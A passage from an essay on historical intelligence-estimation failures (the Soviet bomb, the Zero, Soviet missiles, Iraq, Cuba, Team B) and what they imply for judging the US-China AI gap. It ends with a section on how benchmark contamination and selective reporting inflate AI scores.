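The same report contained a worst case. The Americans had started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. If the Soviets had just started their first reactor and kept up the American pace, they would have a bomb in January 1950. The Soviet Union had started its first experimental reactor in December 1946, and it tested a bomb 32 months later. American experience was therefore a good guide to the Soviet timetable, although Steury argues that it was a poor one. The worst case was five months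 too late because the analysts' starting date was too late by about the same amount. The date of 1953 came from assuming that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets well below the American pace.

Some of the analysts' errors were hard to avoid. They had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were mining in the Urals, and they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the wartime American bomb project or how much priority Stalin had given the bomb since 1945. But espionage explains only part of the error. Burr says that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Adding two years to the date of the test gives August 1951, which is still nearly two years before the date that the CIA thought most probable.

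The rest of the error came from assumptions, mainly that the Soviets had no more ore than prewar surveys showed and that the export restrictions were working. In mid-1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, but it didn't change its estimated date for the bomb.

The Americans discovered their error by sampling the air. On September 3, 1949, a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters for catching radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The detection system had already produced 111 false alarms, so the Americans collected more air, examined rainwater and asked the British to fly their own sampling missions. The debris showed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. The system had been in routine operation only since that spring. Without it, the analysts might have gone on predicting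 a Soviet bomb in 1953 for some time, since the Soviet government did not want to announce the test.

### The Zero

Japan's navy first sent its new Zero fighter to China in the summer of 1940. That September, Zeros shot down more than a dozen Chinese fighters near Chongqing without losing a plane. Some Zeros were based at Hankow, in central China. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Naval Air Operations in the Philippines Invasion* notes the plane's exceptionally long range. Claire Chennault, a retired American officer who advised the Chinese air force, sent reports on the Zero to Washington, but by his own account officials there ignored them. Much of this story depends on Chennault's memoirs, which are also a source for *Claire Lee Chennault*, an article in the CIA's journal.

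The US Navy circulated a description of the Zero in September 1941, and a fighter pilot named John Thach took it seriously enough to work out a tactic against the plane before the attack on Pearl Harbor. But this information had not changed the general opinion of Japanese aircraft.

That opinion was that Japan copied foreign designs. *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, by the historian Justin Pyke in From Balloons to Drones, describes how American observers explained away evidence to the contrary. They had excellent information about one Japanese carrier bomber, but did not conclude from it that Japan had begun to design its own planes. They assumed that another bomber, the Japanese-designed G3M, was a copy of a German Junkers, while a different report called it a Heinkel with Junkers ailerons.

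In December 1941 Zeros flew from Formosa (now Taiwan) to attack airfields in the Philippines, roughly 500 miles away, and returned. No American fighter in the Pacific had that range or could turn as tightly. The Zero's designers had achieved this partly by leaving out armor and self-sealing fuel tanks, which American designers would not have done. The Americans first corrected their estimate of the Zero through combat. In July 1942 they also recovered a nearly intact one from an island off Alaska. After repairs, their test pilots found weaknesses, such as slow rolling at high speed, that earlier reports had not revealed.

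Racial prejudice is a common explanation for the mistake, and there is good evidence that it played a part. The British commander in the Far East, Robert Brooke-Popham, looked at Japanese troops across the border from Hong Kong and doubted that they could form an intelligent fighting force. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article written for CIA officers, Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking for some of the errors made before the attack.

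But prejudice cannot explain the timing. According to Pyke (2017), American assessments of Japanese air power were accurate throughout the 1920s, when prejudice was presumably no weaker. They got worse after 1937, when the war in China began and the Americans lost almost all access to information about Japan's aircraft, tactics and pilots. The belief that Japan copied had also once been reasonable, since Japan had spent the 1920s learning from Western countries. Secrecy explains why the Americans knew so little after 1937. Prejudice better explains why they misread the evidence they did get, though an outdated belief alone could have had the same effect.

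The Americans were much better at judging Japan's industry than its aircraft. Pyke found that they knew throughout the period that Japan lacked the factories and raw materials for a long war, and he thinks this mattered more in the end than their mistakes about aircraft. An analyst today could likewise recognize that a country has few AI chips but underestimate its one excellent model.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

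By 1964 American satellites were regularly photographing Soviet missile sites, so intelligence agencies could count launchers instead of guessing. That October, their joint National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1964), correctly put the number of intercontinental missile launchers at about 200 and forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1970. The actual number in 1970 was 1,371.

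The drafters wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union "aims at matching the US" in numbers of intercontinental weapons. They reasoned that the United States would notice an attempt and outbuild it, that the Soviet economy could not easily bear the cost, and that a few hundred missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Deployment had also paused in 1962 and 1963 while the Soviets moved from one generation of missiles to the next. The drafters thought the force would reach 700 only if the Soviets began deploying a new, small missile quickly in about 1967. The Soviets did deploy such a missile, the SS-11, and eventually built more than 1,000 launchers for it. Even the Air Force, which had greatly overestimated the Soviet force during the missile gap, forecast only 600 to 900 in its dissent.

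The same error recurred for years. The figures below come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history that compares the estimates with what the Soviets built.

| Date of estimate | Launchers forecast | Forecast for | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | Mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
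| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | Mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In all five cases, even the high end of the range was too low. The last two misses would probably have been larger if an arms control agreement had not frozen the number of launchers in 1972. Forecasts for a year or two ahead were much better, because silos take a long time to dig and satellites could photograph the work. For later years, analysts had to predict what Soviet leaders would decide. From 1965 the agencies raised their forecasts each year, but as late as 1968 they expected no more than 1,500 launchers by 1978.

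The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these errors famous in 1974, in two articles for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The estimates were still secret, so he compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had published each year with what the Soviets later deployed. He found that the Soviets had usually built more than even the high end of the forecast. Wohlstetter was arguing against a popular theory that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and so drove an arms race with itself. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) credits him with showing that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs.

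One of the two main replies to Wohlstetter concerns his choice of period and weapon. His comparison started in the early 1960s, after the bomber and missile scares. Had it started in 1955, it would have included some of the largest overestimates of the Cold War. The agencies also did not underestimate everything in the 1960s. Garthoff notes that they said a Soviet system of up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers was possible, whereas the Soviets ended up with one site limited to 100.

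The other reply is that launchers were the wrong thing to count. Garthoff, who had helped write some of the earlier estimates, points out that the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, slightly more than the Soviet Union added in the following five years. The Americans then stopped adding launchers and put several warheads on each missile instead. In 1980 they still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the Soviets had pulled far ahead, but it doesn't justify the forecasts, because the agencies had set out to predict the number of launchers and got it badly wrong.

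### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s international inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was still there. Western agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb and watched for purchases of parts for centrifuges, the usual modern means of enriching uranium. Most published estimates in 1990 put an Iraqi bomb at least five years away, although some officials warned that Iraq might build a crude one much sooner.

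Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it had put more effort into electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms needed for a bomb curve slightly more than the heavier ones, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It gave them up soon after the war because they used enormous amounts of electricity and other methods were cheaper, and it later declassified much of the technology. Few people were looking for calutrons in 1990, since no advanced country would have chosen them.

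Inspectors found them only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive searches. In June 1991, acting on a defector's information, they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The official American study of the air campaign found that planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began. Inspectors eventually identified more than twenty.

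It is less clear how badly the agencies had misjudged when Iraq would have a bomb. Iraq had produced only small amounts of enriched uranium, none of it suitable for a weapon, and experts still disagreed years later about how much longer it would have needed. The agencies' clearest mistakes were about the size of the program and how it enriched uranium.

### Whether one error causes the next

In chronological order, these errors seem to alternate. The United States overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960, underestimated them for most of that decade and overestimated them again in the 1970s. It underestimated Iraq before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. If each correction tends to go too far, analysts who have just been surprised by a rival's strength should worry about overestimating it next.

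The best evidence for this comes from the 1970s. Garthoff says directly that the low forecasts of the 1960s increased later alarm about Soviet missiles. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces how the office that drafted the estimates lost policymakers' confidence until the CIA's director abolished it in 1973. It also shows that the Nixon administration wanted estimates that suited its policies, so the office might have been in trouble even with better forecasts. In 1976 the CIA gave its secret data to a panel of outside critics known as Team B. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) accused the agencies of consistently underestimating the Soviet effort and blamed this mostly on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks like the estimator.

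Team B was right about the record of the 1960s, but its own forecasts were far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It also overrated the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles. American intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as a reason for concern. Other forecasts were also too high. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union had 10,700 strategic warheads of all kinds in 1990.

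Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq also found signs that assessments before the 2003 invasion had overreacted to earlier mistakes. The link between the missile gap and the low forecasts that followed is much weaker. The agencies' estimates in late 1961 and 1962 were still somewhat too high, and the later ones gave specific reasons for expecting a small force. I know of no document in which the drafters said they were compensating for the missile gap.

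The alternation between underestimates and overestimates looks less regular in a longer list of cases. After the surprise of 1949, the US Air Force overestimated how soon the Soviets would have a usable atomic arsenal, which fits the pattern. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says that the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another shock. But the bomber and missile scares were then two overestimates in a row. The full list from 1949 to the 1970s has seven errors, and their direction changes five times out of a possible six. Seven coin tosses would produce at least five changes about 11 percent of the time, and historians did not choose these cases at random.

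The agencies also made opposite errors at the same time. In February 1960, they were greatly overestimating the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States, but they expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. The Soviets built 709. The agencies had assumed that the Soviets cared most about the weapons that Americans cared most about. A general mood of alarm or complacency cannot explain errors in both directions.

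Overcorrection is a danger, but there are too few cases to predict the direction of the next error from the last one. The sensible response to a surprise is to correct the particular belief that failed. The discovery of Iraq's calutrons showed that Iraq could hide a large program from inspectors, but it didn't show that Iraq would always have one. Similarly, the appearance of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was a good reason to doubt the method behind estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but it was weak evidence that the gap had vanished.

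### Borrowed technology and the rival's past pace

In three of the four cases, the rival drew on foreign work. The Soviet Union had German scientists and stolen American designs, and it knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. Japan learned to build aircraft from Western companies and advisers before it designed the Zero. Iraq used a method that the Americans had already developed and largely published. A country that borrows in this way can skip years of failed experiments, so its earlier record is a poor basis for predicting how fast it will move. AI developers may have a similar shortcut in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

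Analysts also had trouble recognizing progress made with methods their own countries would not have used. The Soviets used poor ore, Japan built a fighter without armor, and Iraq chose calutrons. Each choice had drawbacks that gave Western engineers good reason to reject it for themselves, but a country that cannot get the best ore, engines or centrifuges may find an inferior method worthwhile.

The Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s involved less borrowing and no unfamiliar technology, but a pause in deployment misled analysts. They had watched the Soviets deploy missiles slowly and then almost stop, and they expected a moderate pace to continue. The Soviets were waiting for a missile they could mass-produce.

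This matters most for the forward-looking lag. In the made-up example from the first section, the follower needed ten months to gain 20 points. If it borrows a better method and gains 5 points a month instead of 2, it needs only four months. An analyst who calculates the follower's speed from the previous two years will not see the change until several of those months have passed.

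## How estimators mislead themselves, and which remedies work

Analysts sometimes had the right evidence and explained it away. In 1947 they knew about the calcium shipments that pointed to a large Soviet reactor program, but concluded that the program must be struggling. That error came from how they filled the gaps in their knowledge, so more evidence might not have prevented it. Other errors arose because analysts, or their organizations, stood to lose more by guessing wrong in one direction than in the other.

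### Mirror-imaging and the missiles in Cuba

The largest gap in analysts' knowledge is usually what a foreign government wants. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes how they fill it by assuming that the other government will do what their own would do in the same circumstances. They rarely notice, because an assumption from their own culture feels like common sense. In 1977, for example, American agencies saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful, but the country went on to build six.

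The best-known case is Cuba. In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began delivering large quantities of arms to the island. CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate that the intelligence agencies jointly approved on September 19, described the main purpose as defending Fidel Castro's government. The drafters recognized that nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring Moscow "considerable military advantage", but they thought a submarine base more likely and judged that either would be inconsistent with past Soviet behavior. On October 14 a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

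Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, argues in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the evidence was too thin to support any other conclusion. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports in six months, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have caused alarm, and none of them had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. So the drafters reasoned from Soviet caution in earlier crises and from American anger about Cuba, which they assumed Moscow understood.

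Critics told Kent that he should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that his office already employed Soviet specialists to do that. He thought that Nikita Khrushchev had misjudged the American mood, which the drafters had judged correctly, and that they were wrong only because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

That defense is only partly convincing. The forecast may have been reasonable even though it turned out wrong. But the drafters had to predict what Khrushchev would do, which depended on what he believed about the Americans. They assumed he knew what they knew about how Washington would react. This is a milder form of mirror-imaging than assuming a rival shares one's values, and probably harder to notice.

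Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look stronger. Garthoff describes how American analysts measured Soviet air defenses almost entirely against America's long-range bombers, and could not understand why Moscow spent so much on defenses that those bombers could beat. Soviet planners also had to worry about the other air forces around their borders. Some American analysts, especially in the Air Force, wrongly concluded that one of the anti-aircraft missiles must secretly be able to shoot down ballistic missiles.

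An analyst's own country is still a useful source of first guesses. The American timetable for building an atomic bomb closely matched the Soviet one. In the 1960s, as Garthoff points out, the United States was deploying more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles for deterrence while its analysts assumed that a few hundred would satisfy the Soviets. Their forecasts would have been much better if they had expected the Soviets to act as the United States was acting, rather than to follow the American theory of deterrence.

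### Worst-case reasoning

Intelligence agencies usually suffer more for a surprise than for a false alarm. Garthoff, who worked on some of these estimates, writes that drafters leaned toward the most plausible bad case because they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to too much insurance. In the early Cold War, the drafters repeatedly described how strong the Soviets might be in one and a half to two years, and that date kept moving later. In August 1950, a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

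The size of the hedge follows from the costs. Suppose an underestimate costs the analyst *k* times as much as an overestimate of the same size. Raising the figure slightly adds 1 unit of cost if the truth lies below it and saves *k* units if the truth lies above it. The analyst does best to stop where the two balance:

P(truth is below the figure) = *k* / (*k* + 1).

If *k* is 4, the analyst should report a figure that has an 80 percent chance of overestimating the rival's capability. Suppose an agency thinks a rival's AI is between two and ten months behind, with every value in that range equally likely. Its middle estimate is six months. If it fears underrating the rival four times as much as overrating it, it will report a gap of 3.6 months.

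A planner may be right to prepare for 3.6 months, but it is a mistake to treat that number as the agency's best guess and add another safety margin. Kent called worst-case estimates even more tempting than making no estimate, because nobody can then accuse the estimator of complacency. He expected readers either to stop listening or to become frightened and make a drastically wrong decision.

Colleagues can also push an analyst toward the worst case. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack. The State Department's intelligence office and all the military intelligence offices dissented, and the CIA dropped the judgment two months later.

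### Institutional interest

During the missile gap, each armed service's estimate suited its own budget. The Air Force gave high figures, which justified buying more of its bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the low ones. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1966. The Soviet force stayed at about 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

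Analysts can produce this pattern without lying. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviets stopped testing their intercontinental missile for a long period. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had unresolved problems, while the Air Force thought it worked and deployment had begun. Both explanations were possible, and each service accepted the one that suited it. The Army and Navy were right, but their conclusion also served their interests, so their accuracy doesn't prove they were impartial. A few years later, when nearly everyone was forecasting too few Soviet missiles, the Air Force's higher forecast was the least wrong.

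Interests can also lead analysts to underrate a rival. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who chaired Team B, says the Nixon White House disliked estimates that threatened its policy of détente. According to his *Team B* (Pipes 1986), the White House asked for technical data without political judgment, and analysts then built their assumptions about Soviet aims into the technical analysis, where nobody examined them.

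### Team B

The Team B exercise of 1976 was an attempt to correct such errors by competition. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and public figures, thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet progress. In 1975 the board asked President Ford to let outsiders analyze the same secret data. CIA director William Colby resisted and offered a review of the CIA's record instead. Pipes quotes the board's executive secretary as saying that the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the experiment.

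Three outside panels took part. Two examined Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. The third, under Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and is the one most writers mean by "Team B". Pipes asked whether his panel should judge between points of view or argue for one. Officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. According to Team B's report, the task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official drafters thought. Nobody was asked to argue that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

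Pipes's panel first met on August 25, 1976, and exchanged drafts with Team A, the official drafters, in late October. On November 5 the two sides debated at CIA headquarters. The agency sent junior analysts to face generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes recalls that one analyst, unable to answer a question, sat with his mouth open for what seemed an endless time. The outcome of such a debate depends at least as much on seniority and quickness as on evidence.

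The panel was right that the missile forecasts of the 1960s were too low. It also rightly criticized the official estimates for concentrating on equipment and neglecting Soviet military writing, much of which was about how to fight and win a nuclear war. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), agreed that the official 1976 discussion of Soviet aims was too brief to be useful.

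The panel's own predictions were poor, and not only about bombers. It expected the Soviets to field a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which they never did. It also said the needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future, but according to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years.

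Its claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which nearly all the officials stressed that they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Officials have reason to describe their own side as defensive, so this testimony needs support. Soviet documents provide some. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that Soviet leaders had decided around 1970 to put new missiles in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to strike back.

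Missile accuracy is the clearest test because Soviet records now show the true figures. Before the exercise, American agencies thought that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 meters of their targets. The outsiders argued that the missiles were more accurate, and later estimates generally used about 400 meters. The true figure was 650 to 700 meters. A standard measure of the threat to a missile silo depends on the inverse square of this distance, so the estimated threat rose from roughly double its true value to nearly triple.

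The Senate committee found the exchanges with the two technical panels, on missile accuracy and air defenses, the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give-and-take. But at least on missile accuracy, the estimate got worse after a good discussion. The outsiders may not have caused the change. Garthoff attributes the later revisions to new evidence and thinks the exercise had little direct effect. Pipes says Team A's final presentation agreed with his panel on every essential point. The committee rejected a press report that the official estimate had turned around 180 degrees.

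The senators also disagreed about the lesson. The committee supported outside criticism in principle, but thought that choosing members from one side of the debate had decided the panel's conclusions in advance. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that the panel was meant to be one-sided, just as a similar panel on the missile gap should have consisted of people who doubted the gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of the two estimates while refusing to ask which was correct.

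Wallop was right about that, and the Soviet records that have appeared since mostly count against the panel he was defending. Moynihan had a point too. Courts use one-sided advocates, but they hear both sides and someone else decides. Bush's experiment had no panel arguing that the official estimate was too high, and nobody had to record predictions that a third party could score later. Garthoff's suggestion that the country had really needed a "Team C" comes closer to a usable lesson than *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 Los Angeles Times opinion article that blames the whole concept for later intelligence failures.

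### What trials of the remedies have found

Warning people about bias is the easiest remedy. Kent's essay describes prejudice, wishful thinking and resistance to new ideas well, but he was sure his office had avoided them when assessing Cuba. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from the same episode that awareness of mental traps is not enough.

Role-playing is another old remedy. Kent tells of an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff that included some former Communists. They soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that, he thought, no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

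Heuer's own remedy, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is now one of the best-known techniques in intelligence work. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Here is how the technique would apply to DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, using evidence from the first section.

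| Evidence | Level with the best US models | Behind; DeepSeek chose favorable tests | Behind; DeepSeek trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's charts show near-parity | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same score | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on a private programming test | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro trailed by three to six months | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

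The exercise shows that CAISI's successful repetition is not evidence against contamination, since a model that had memorized the answers would score well for any tester. It also shows that none of this evidence helps distinguish between the last two explanations. But a simple table like this doesn't show how badly a piece of evidence fits an explanation, or how likely each explanation was to begin with.

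Those omissions may explain why the technique has done poorly in trials. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a puzzle with a known answer. The analysts had to judge how likely an invented person was to belong to each of four tribes, using population shares and a list of characteristics. Half had just learned the technique and used it, and the rest worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts, probably the same ones. They found that the trained analysts skipped steps, and they found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what you already believe).

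Other trials had similar results. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) asked 24 people to work out the cause of an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The technique reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience in analysis. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that it did not reduce that bias by a statistically significant amount in a fictional intelligence case. These trials were small and artificial, so they can't rule out a modest benefit in real work, but they give no reason to trust an estimate more because its drafters used the technique.

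The evidence on devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to attack the group's view, is more encouraging but comes mostly from business exercises. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups of business students who used it made better recommendations than groups who sought consensus. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared assigned devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, and found that real dissent stimulated better thinking. If that carries over to intelligence, an agency would do better to protect a dissenter than to ask a believer to play one. The head of Army intelligence, who objected to the bomber forecast in 1957, was one such dissenter.

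Base rates have better support from research on forecasting. A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases, and an analyst can start from it before considering what is special about the current case. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament to receive training or none. The training taught base rates along with several other habits, and it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. That would reduce a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour. The trial could not show how much of the gain came from base rates.

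Base rates can also mislead. The Cuba estimate relied partly on one, since the drafters knew of no case in which Moscow had put such missiles outside its own territory. Strong evidence has to outweigh a base rate, as it did in 1949, when radioactive dust revealed the Soviet bomb after a long run of false alarms.

The largest improvement came when Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged the results across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would help less in an agency whose analysts all read the same reports. It could not have removed an assumption about Khrushchev that all the analysts shared.

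### Why famous failures give no error rate

Kent's office and its partner agencies produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year. At that pace they would have completed between 1,150 and 1,840 from 1950 to 1973. Historians regularly discuss perhaps a dozen of them. People remember those because they failed and something important followed.

Dividing twelve by 1,150 would be just as misleading, because many failures had no consequences and people forgot them. Garthoff notes that in the 1950s the agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers and uranium production, and overestimated submarines and fighter aircraft. None of these errors significantly influenced policy. Other estimates were too vague to check.

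It is better to collect forecasts before knowing how they turned out. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) did something close to this with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good overall. The analysts erred mostly by being less confident than their record justified. But many of the questions were easier than predicting Khrushchev's next move, so this result doesn't give an error rate for hard cases either.

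The same selection affects what people remember about AI. Kimi K3 made headlines in July 2026 because it was better than people expected. Chinese models that perform about as well as forecasters expected get little attention, so a list of surprises will make the usual estimates look less accurate than they are.

### What Chinese developers want

An American analyst can easily assume that Chinese companies want to build the most capable general model, release models on the same schedule as American companies, and value the same tests. Much of this is well supported for the leading companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has repeatedly said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan for reaching superintelligence. DeepSeek reports its scores on many of the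 tests American companies use.

The Chinese government seems to have somewhat different priorities. In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, whose headline targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. On one reading, China puts cheap and widespread use first, and would consider a small model that runs in every factory a greater success than the world's best model. If so, an analyst who ranks countries only by their best model would miss most of what China is trying to do.

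This argument has a serious weakness. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and a company without enough chips to train and run the largest models will build efficient ones whatever it would prefer. Efficient models are therefore poor evidence of what China wants. Seeing how the same companies used a large new supply of chips would reveal more. China's 2017 national AI plan also called for world leadership by 2030, so the government has not clearly given up on building the most advanced AI. Even if China is aiming for widespread adoption, it may not achieve it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that China has been worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

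The assumption about schedules is less safe. If Chinese developers do less safety testing before release, as scaling01 believes, their published models are closer to their best internal ones. An analyst who assumes an American-style delay would then credit them with hidden models they don't have. Chinese companies also tend to release models around the Lunar New Year, and Alibaba launched one on the first day of the holiday in 2025. A gap measured just before the holiday may look much larger than one measured just after.

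DeepSeek's reports on its V3 and R1 models included Chinese-language benchmarks that American comparisons usually omit. Those comparisons could therefore miss abilities that Chinese customers pay for, but the omission is less likely to explain a large deficit in programming.

### Who gains from a large gap and who from a small one

Almost everyone who publishes a figure for the gap has some use for it, and many can use either answer.

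| Who | What a large gap helps them argue | What a small gap helps them argue |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Foreign customers should buy American; chip controls are working | AI programs need more money; controls should be tighter |
| US developers | Customers should pay more for American models | Government should regulate less and help more |
| Chinese government | Other countries need not fear China | Its technology policy is succeeding |
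| Chinese developers | They need chips and state support | Customers and investors should choose them |
| US advocates of open models | Little | America should fund open models of its own |

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In March, OpenAI had told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", in a submission that asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. In November, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, said China was going to win the AI race. Each of these statements may be true, and Lutnick's remarks don't make CAISI's measurements wrong.

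Independent evaluators and commentators have interests too. The ranking company Arena raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Epoch AI built a difficult mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI. Journalists and analysts get more readers when the gap appears to have changed.

The same organization can gain from either answer, so what the speaker wanted at the time is a better guide to the bias in its figure than the organization's identity. In January 2026, two days after the Chinese developer Zhipu AI went public in Hong Kong, its founder, Tang Jie, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States might be widening. New shareholders were unlikely to welcome this, so his statement deserves more weight than a claim of parity in a sales presentation, though a Chinese company short of chips also has reason to say that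 it needs help.

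## Judging how far reported AI scores are inflated

Knowing who gains from a score helps an analyst guess which way it is biased, but not by how much. A reported score consists of what the model would get on fresh questions of the same kind, plus whatever gaming has added. The gap between two countries' scores is therefore

reported gap = real gap − (follower's inflation − leader's inflation).

If gaming adds eight points to both countries' scores, both countries look more capable than they are, but the gap between their scores is still accurate. An analyst who finds that a rival's score is inflated therefore still has to determine whether it is inflated more than domestic scores, and most research on gaming doesn't address that.

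### How a score rises without the ability

The oldest problem is that test questions leak into training data. When OpenAI checked GPT-3 in 2020, it flagged more than 90 percent of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5 percent of a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word, in the training data of Olmo 3, an American model, even though its developers had tried to filter such questions out. The developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the Olmo team publishes its training data, which almost no leading developer in either country does.

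Near-copies of test questions are harder to filter. A training problem may have different wording and names from a test problem but need the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, sampling 1 percent of the largest part, and found near-copies of every problem in one programming benchmark and 76 percent of the problems in another. They then ran the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have described in their technical reports. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the near-copies.

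Researchers trained models on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and tested them on the other half. When near-copies made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so the models had learned something about the test rather than about reasoning in general, though the evidence for this is weak for MuSR because the model was close to guessing on the related test. The gain on unseen questions also means that keeping some of a benchmark's questions secret gives little protection if the rest are public and developers train on problems like them.

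Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a model trails its rival by 5 points on average across 20 tests, and the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 8 points. It will still lead on about five of the tests, and a chart of only those five will show it ahead even though every score is accurate. The simplest check is to compare the chart with the developer's previous one and ask why any benchmark was dropped.

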